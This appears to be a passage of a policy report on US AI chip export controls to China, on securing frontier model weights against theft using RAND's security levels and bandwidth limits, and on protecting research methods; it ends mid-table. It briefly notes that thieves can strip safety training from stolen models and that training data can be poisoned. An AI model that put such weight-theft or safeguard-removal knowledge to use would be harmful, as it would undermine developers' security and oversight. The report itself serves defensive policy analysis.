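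In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a far larger concession because its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20. He argued that the sales would keep American chipmakers ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the policy into effect on 13 January, introducing case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the seller must show that the export will not reduce the supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

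The testing requirement also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, because chips on their way from Taiwan to China now enter the United States for testing. Trump had announced that the United States would take 25 per cent of the revenue, but the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, forbids fees for licences. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government may have chosen a tariff to avoid this ban. Critics still consider the arrangement unlawful, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

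### What the bureau approved and what China received

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the number of chips requested for China at 3.4 million. About a quarter of these, 879,868, were approved between December 2025 and May 2026.

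The committee objects mainly to the buyers. The bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, which had sought roughly 950,000, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 per cent of the total, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on it for the whole period. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* explains that the Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew them, and listed them again in June. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not block chip sales, but the Pentagon had warned about Tencent for a year before another department approved its chips.

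Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. One application, from April 2026, covered 40,800 H200s for New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The group that owns this company also owns 80 per cent of a manufacturer of parts for Chinese radar and missile systems, according to research by the New York Times and Strider Technologies cited in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) on RedState, a partisan site. Sellers have an obvious interest in a low rating, so case-by-case review works only if the bureau checks such ownership itself.

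Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. None had arrived by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing had also held up the trade, allowing the purchases only from around the middle of the year. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, about 9 per cent of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, including licensed ones.

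The approvals still show how much computing power the administration was willing to sell. The records do not name the exact models. Tencent's 150,000 chips were half Nvidia and half AMD, but no such split is public for the total. An upper bound on the training compute therefore assumes that all the chips were MI325Xs, the faster of the two on paper at about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If they all ran at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, they would perform

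879,868 × (1.3 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁷ operations.

Chips never reach full speed in real training runs. If all the chips were H200s and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, like the chips that trained the imaginary Alder, the total would be 3.0 × 10²⁷ operations. That is six times Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4 and more than 500 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. No single laboratory would have had all the chips, but Tencent's 150,000 alone could have supplied about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, as much as xAI may have used for Grok 4.

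### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers mostly rely on false paperwork. In one scheme that Centre Law Group describes, they falsified end-user certificates, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods, and then moved the goods through places such as Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. US authorities seized more than $50 million in assets. Once the first buyer has passed the seller's checks, nobody routinely checks where the chips go next. The total number of smuggled chips is unknown because court cases reveal only the smugglers who were caught.

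A front company can also order chips directly from a factory. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in December 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain a chip from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses this route by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is meant for an AI data centre unless they have grounds to believe otherwise, such as an order from an approved designer. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can overcome that presumption.

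The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating it in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the handover followed a call from Nvidia's lawyers to the Commerce agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

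On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex diverted chips and plans to challenge the decision, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

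Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says the listing has no effect on Megaspeed's access to AI chips, because the bureau left out the foreign direct product rule. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his objection but notes that foreign-made chips escape control only if no other US rule covers them. The worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule probably covers the most advanced chips, which since 19 November have needed a licence for all three countries unless the recipient is an American company. The omission seems more serious for other foreign-made equipment that a data centre needs.

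The bureau had not listed any company since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Evidence against a company may therefore not be enough to get it listed while the two governments are negotiating.

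### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia does not have to smuggle them into China. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the November 2026 rule a significant exception to it.

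The new rule controls what happens to the chip, and it requires a licence once a supplier knows that a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is the full capacity of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed per chip assumed for Alder, 750 chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. They would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and about 13 years to train Alder. A Chinese company could still use a cluster of this size to serve customers or train a small model.

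| | TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| One H200 | 16,000 | 1 |
| Threshold for remote access, November 2026 | 12 million | 750 |
| The H800s that trained DeepSeek V3 | 33 million | 2,048 |
| Diffusion Rule cap for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| Chips approved for China by May 2026, if all were H200s | 14 billion | 880,000 |

To guard against evasion, the bureau adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers a provider that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after installing its chips needs a licence at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).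 Data centres that already had such customers above the threshold when the rule took effect have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

Suppliers have to ask a data centre who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A laboratory could still get access through a company whose Chinese parent is hard to trace, or rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Chips split up this way would be of little use for one large training run, which needs constant communication between chips, but they would work for answering questions from the laboratory's own customers.

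The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt but must file monthly reports. Malaysia has said it will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help reveal undeclared clusters.

A court might decide that the bureau has exceeded its powers. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law for this purpose. Congress hasn't passed that bill but may settle the question in the annual defence bill.

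### Three bills in the defence bill

Lawmakers had worked for months on tighter chip controls when a scandal at Nvidia increased support for them. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned and returned 11 days later. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Sponsors from both parties cited the affair when they asked congressional leaders to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027.

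By 4 December 2026 they had largely succeeded. House and Senate leaders and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to the reporter Maggie Eastland. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures are likely to become law, but they could still change. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. This time the administration has suggested wording for two of the bills but endorsed none of the three.

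As first proposed in December 2025, the AI Overwatch Act would have treated AI chips like weapons, requiring the government to notify Congress before an adversary could buy any chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The current version goes further and bans sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier about drafts then in circulation, call it permanent. Either Congress weakened the ban in the last days of negotiation or one of the accounts is wrong.

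*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Mast proposed in June, would put the licence requirement into the Export Control Reform Act itself. The ban would change little at first, because Trump says he doesn't want China to have Blackwell chips anyway, but he could no longer reverse it by regulation, as he did with the H200. The White House also helped write the bill's provisions against renting advanced chips abroad. If these provisions pass, a legal challenge to the bureau's new rule would probably become much harder.

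The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling by requiring the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill's passage, to mandate a security mechanism for every advanced chip that leaves the country, so that officials can check whether someone has diverted it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Commerce could choose between several mechanisms, including electronic location checks and "periodic" visits to the data centre. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when inspectors will come can move chips in or out beforehand. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until the end of 2030.

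Location checks rely on the speed of light. Suppose that a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor declares 1,000 H200s. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends each chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance to the chip is at most

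300 × t / 2 = 150t kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away and would need at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the key that the chip uses to sign its replies and lets another machine in Johor answer. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China or may be switched off, so inspectors would still have to visit. Location checks also can't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because those chips stay where their owners say they are.

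Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to call chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install a Nvidia program called Fleet Intelligence. It can show where a chip is, so that US officials can audit the companies. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show how well the software works when an owner tries to falsify a chip's location.

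The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, many of which China still buys from abroad. ASML, the Dutch maker of the scanners that print circuits onto silicon, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the bill, US officials would first negotiate stricter limits with allied governments. The administration would then itself have to impose the controls on foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The latest version would allow servicing with US permission, so the bill's effect on existing Chinese factories would depend on how freely the bureau grants it.

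### Do the controls help Huawei?

Opponents of the controls argue that they strengthen the Chinese chipmakers they were meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, and Trump made a similar argument for allowing sales of the H200. Supporters reply that Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's and that China's AI companies therefore fall behind.

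The dispute depends largely on whether Huawei lacks customers or production capacity. Suppose that Chinese companies want a million AI chips this year and Huawei can make 300,000. If Washington allows the sale of 500,000 H200s, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with 800,000 chips instead of 300,000. Trump's argument holds only if Huawei can make enough chips to meet demand. If it could make a million, the same imports would take half its sales and leave China's total unchanged at a million.

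The available figures point to the first. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The bureau approved more than four times as many American chips for China within about five months, and Chinese companies had asked for 17 times as many. Z.ai's complaint in November 2026 that it couldn't rent enough chips also suggests a shortage. Moolenaar expected Huawei's next chip to be worse than the one with illegally obtained parts, because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories. The company roadmaps that Anthropic cites also show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia in 2027, although Nvidia's growth could widen the gap even if Huawei made more chips every year.

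In the longer run, opponents of the chip controls have a stronger case. Huawei and its suppliers can borrow and build more easily if they know that Nvidia will not return, and Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China. Programmers who move their software to Huawei's chips may not move back. Controls on chipmaking tools can slow Huawei and its suppliers but probably can't stop them for good, since these controls also give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers.

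The evidence that the controls preserve the American lead in models is weaker than the evidence that they limit Chinese compute. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with far less compute. But Chinese laboratories have never faced a strict ban, so this result doesn't show how they would do under one. They have used legally bought H800s, smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres. If the November rule and the three bills work, most of these sources will be closed at once for the first time in 2027.

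Both sides could also be right about different periods. The controls reduce the compute available to Chinese laboratories now, while a stronger Huawei might take until the 2030s to make up the shortfall. A government has much more reason to accept a stronger Huawei later if it expects AGI within a few years than if it expects a contest lasting decades.

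## Securing model weights against theft

Chip controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train a frontier model, but they can't stop anyone from copying one that an American laboratory has already trained. Very few thefts of weights are publicly known. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts one certain leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, from Meta in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in 2024. There may have been other thefts, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years.

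### What a thief gains and still needs

RAND focuses on weights because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can then run the model cheaply. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens, about 750 words, cost less than half a cent.

A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. Suppose the laboratory behind the imaginary Alder stores each of the model's trillion weights in one byte instead of two, as laboratories often do to run a model more cheaply. The file then takes up one terabyte, and a single server with eight H200s could just hold it in memory. A few such servers would be enough for a spy agency, but a large commercial service would need thousands. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

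The thief also has to know the model's architecture (how the weights fit together), though RAND thinks an attacker might work this out from the weights. To run the model well, the thief needs engineers who can spread it over many chips, and software that connects it to tools such as a code editor. DeepSeek has both, though a criminal gang may not have either. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a conference talk, that the thief can also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

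Weights are still easier to guard than methods. Moving such a large file takes time and attracts attention, and most employees need to use the model but don't need to read the file.

### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND's report gave the field most of its vocabulary. Its authors interviewed some 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors. They grouped these into nine categories:

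- running unauthorised code on the laboratory's machines
- misusing employees' passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around that system, for example through a forgotten copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- physical intrusion
- tampering with suppliers' products
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people.

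Attackers have already used most of these methods against real organisations. A laboratory can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, secure software doesn't stop a bribed technician from removing a drive.

RAND also sorted attacks into five classes by the money, skill and infrastructure behind them, and defined a security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

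| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, tracking of all copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
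| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop of an engineer who works on Alder. At SL1, the weights may be on the laptop. At SL2, they are on a server, but the intruder may be able to fetch them with the engineer's permissions, leaving a record in the logs. At SL3, those permissions let the intruder use Alder, but copying the weights requires approval from other employees. At SL4, the intruder might deceive those employees, but the hardware would still limit how fast the weights could be copied out. At SL5, the laptop has no connection to the network that holds the weights.

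The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially large. RAND assumes that leading state hackers know of many flaws in software that its makers haven't discovered, so the most important protections have to be built into hardware. Of the 38 attack vectors, eight are probably feasible for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 should stop, but not for those that SL3 should stop.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the details of SL3 and the basic idea behind SL4 and SL5. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impossible. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying laboratories, so describing a company as "at SL3" is a judgement.

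### Limits on outgoing data

Alder's one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit, or 10⁹ bits, a second, it leaves in

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

If the laboratory installs hardware that lets only one megabit a second out, the same file takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days.

An intruder could finish the fast transfer overnight. The slow one takes three months, which gives the security team time to detect the theft, and the limit on transfer speed holds even if the intruder controls every computer behind it. The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. If China trails by four months and keeps pace, it will have built an equally good model of its own about a month after the transfer ends.

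But 93 days is short when some intruders go undetected for years. A thief willing to lose some quality could compress the weights to half a byte each and finish in 46 days. The limit also has to cover every route out at once, because a thief could otherwise take a copy from another server or carry one out on a drive. It offers almost no protection for methods short enough to fit on a page.

The laboratory also needs to get useful work out of the model. Suppose that 10,000 copies of Alder are doing research inside the protected area, each writing 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Their output is

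10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2 million bytes a second,

or 16 megabits. A limit that allows this much traffic would let the whole file out in under six days if a thief could use all of it. If nine-tenths of the text is the model's private reasoning and never has to leave, the laboratory can lower the limit to 1.6 megabits, and the theft takes 58 days. A public service with a million customers reading at once would need 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to carry off the weights in 83 minutes. Low limits therefore suit a model that works inside the company much better than one that the company sells.

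RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The figures for Alder suggest that the two sides may have had different uses in mind.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND described the goals of SL5 but wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard and mainly covers the measures that take longest to prepare. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this does not imply endorsement.

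The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state's existing spying infrastructure. It is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the outside world.

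Under the draft, the laboratory does its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to any other. Within this network, it keeps the weights in even more restricted areas called weight enclaves. Training and any other work that needs direct access to the weights take place there. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave. To move more than the limit allows, someone has to carry the data on an encrypted storage device. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for the limit, which depends on the size of the model, and they acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

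The buildings resemble those where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have almost no windows, and shielding blocks radio emissions that could reveal what the computers are processing. Staff enter through double doors that admit one person at a time, and nobody may be inside alone. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

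The chips also need protection from the computers around them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor, so a person who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique in 2024, though it was not ready for everyday use. According to Thiergart and colleagues, even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks.

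### Lead times and lost productivity

A laboratory can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre. It has to negotiate security features with chip makers before they complete a design, and the features then take years to reach the market. Building a vetted workforce also takes years. The Task Force therefore wants laboratories to prepare now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even that is longer than the four-month American lead on Epoch AI's index, so a laboratory that waited to switch until it had trained a strategically important model might find that Chinese companies had caught up before the protection was in place.

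Besides writing documents, the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme. No laboratory has publicly shown that it can train a frontier model under the full set of rules.

Those rules would slow daily work. Researchers could not write and run code interactively in an enclave, as most programmers do when debugging, because each change would first have to be tested and signed. Data from outside would be held in a separate area and screened in case it was designed to corrupt a model, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that no reliable screening method exists. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues raise the idea of sites exchanging their results once a day on physical drives, but call it speculative.

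The draft gives researchers more freedom outside the enclaves. They can test unreviewed code in confined environments on the wider isolated network, and models can run their own experiments there. Thiergart had warned in her 2025 talk that the extreme separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the network if they meet the same building rules.

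Nobody has published an estimate of how much these measures would slow research. If American progress runs at 14 index points a year, as assumed earlier, slowing it by a third for a year would reduce the lead by 4.7 points, which is the entire four-month lead. Slowing it by a tenth would reduce the lead by 1.4 points, or about five weeks. A laboratory might accept losing five weeks to prevent repeated thefts, but it probably wouldn't give up the whole lead to prevent a single theft, because the thief's gain would be only temporary.

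### Claims about present security

Laboratories rarely rate themselves on RAND's scale. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they included early limits on outgoing data but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Outsiders can't check how well these protections work.

Companies' security commitments for future models have also been modest. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed two companies' commitments at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That level should stop opportunistic professionals, but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly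 more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since, and this account comes from an advocate of much stronger protection.

Outside estimates, none of them audits, have risen slightly. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some still much lower, though she stressed that this was her own impression. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. *After Mythos* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more pessimistic and describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. If this is right, most of them fall short of SL3, which by definition should stop criminal syndicates.

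A few incidents have become public, but they don't settle the question. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor. Being able to use the model does not mean the group could copy its weights, but the incident does show how outsiders can gain access through a supplier even when the laboratory itself does not let them in.

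Even members of Congress have to ask the companies for basic facts. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request data on all known attempts by China or other adversaries to access their model weights, and details of their defences. The companies did not immediately comment, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (in French translation).

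An audit would need outside testers and agreed tests. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief approve its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier simulated attacks came second in value for money. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and they disclose that they could profit from their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for this bias.

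### Can a model in daily use withstand a state?

RAND's experts disagreed more about what it would take to stop the most capable attackers than about almost anything else. At one extreme, some thought SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, would be enough against every attacker. At the other, some said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A year later, IFP similarly claimed that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attack.

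Pessimists about securing model weights can point to past breaches of American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. Several national security experts told RAND that most such attacks by the best-equipped states never become public, so the known cases understate the danger. An attacker with a state's resources can also reuse flaws and equipment it has collected over years instead of inventing a new method for every target.

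This record shows that well-funded organisations can fail, but none of them had built its defences around a few very large files. A laboratory can keep those files in one place, let almost nobody read them and physically limit how fast they can leave. RAND's definition of SL5 also requires only that the system would plausibly stop *most* top-priority operations, and even the most capable states carry out only a handful of those. A defence that forced China to spend several years and a billion dollars on stealing a single model would be worth having, because the model would probably be out of date by then.

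Serving customers remains the hardest case, because a model that answers questions from the public needs an outside connection. RAND exempts such production use from SL5's complete isolation. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a laboratory could run models at all under SL5. The 2026 draft allows internal use but bans every external connection from the protected network. A laboratory could still keep its newest model inside that network and sell an older or smaller one from less secure servers, which would protect the part of the American lead that lies in unreleased models. But to sell its best model, the laboratory would have to move a copy of the weights out of SL5.

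The pessimists therefore currently have the stronger case about commercial frontier models. An isolated system might resist theft for long enough to matter, but only tests by very capable attackers could show whether it does.

### What government help would change

IFP argues that the market will not produce SL5 on its own, because a laboratory that invests heavily in security bears the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company might lose nothing in peacetime. Its competitors, meanwhile, would spend their money on better models.

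The government already has some of what the laboratories lack. American intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are targeting AI companies, but they can share the details only with employees who have security clearances. The agencies also have encryption equipment that private companies usually can't buy and secret methods of protecting hardware from tampering. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private background checks would be thorough enough for SL5 and suggest that the government may have to take part in vetting.

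The government could also test the defences in a way that no private firm can. IFP wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every three months. They would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and each laboratory would have to fix the weaknesses they found. Such exercises would come closer to an audit than anything now public. The results would probably be classified, so the public would still have to trust a summary.

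IFP's most expensive proposal is a government-owned SL5 data centre, run with help from private partners, that would cost tens of billions of dollars. A small pilot would come first. It would run finished models but not train large ones, and in an emergency it could house a model found to be dangerous after training. As an earlier step, IAPS wants the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to speed up work on technical standards for high-security data centres.

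Government involvement would also bring problems. The intelligence agencies have failed to keep some of their own hacking tools secret, and Thiergart considers the normal clearance process too slow for the AI industry. Many of the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted the US government to add a threat of retaliation, and ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority. IFP would fund only the ability to impose SL5 now and decide later whether to impose it, which should slow researchers little until that decision is made.

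## Protecting research secrets and screening people

Even a data centre that no foreign state could break into would not keep a laboratory's methods secret, because researchers know the methods and take that knowledge with them when they leave work. A laboratory can keep model weights on a few servers, but researchers have to read, discuss and change its methods, so the methods end up in source code, chat messages and slides for managers.

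### What a stolen method is worth

Suppose that Alder's developers discover a way of ordering the training data that halves the compute needed for a given result. They can explain it in 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. The one-megabit limit that would hold up Alder's weights for 93 days lets this page through in a fortieth of a second. A Chinese laboratory with 17,500 chips, half as many as Alder's developers used, would have needed 200 days to train an equally good model. With the page it needs

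(0.5 × 1.2 × 10²⁶) / (17,500 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 100 days.

Stealing the method helps this training run as much as adding 17,500 chips would, and no export control applies to the theft. Savings from independent methods multiply, so three methods that each halve the compute would together cut it to an eighth.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method that halves the compute needed is therefore worth roughly eight months of average progress in methods. A thief gains less if it would soon have found the method itself, and nothing if the thief lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Chinese laboratories do find methods of their own. The report attributes DeepSeek's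 strong results with little compute at least partly to better algorithms.

Insights differ in how easily they leak. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorise. Smaller insights can be just as valuable, and the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Competitors can recognise some ideas from the finished product, such as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but other tricks leave no visible trace.

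### RAND's five levels for insights

The 2026 report extends RAND's scale for weights with five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which address the same five classes of attacker. Each level builds on the protections for weights at the corresponding level. A laboratory can still choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for example by protecting its weights against states and its methods only against opportunistic professionals.

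| Level | Main additions | What a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on important computers, private AI systems for internal tests | Almost nothing |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices and channels, exit procedures for departing staff | Some results stay within the team |
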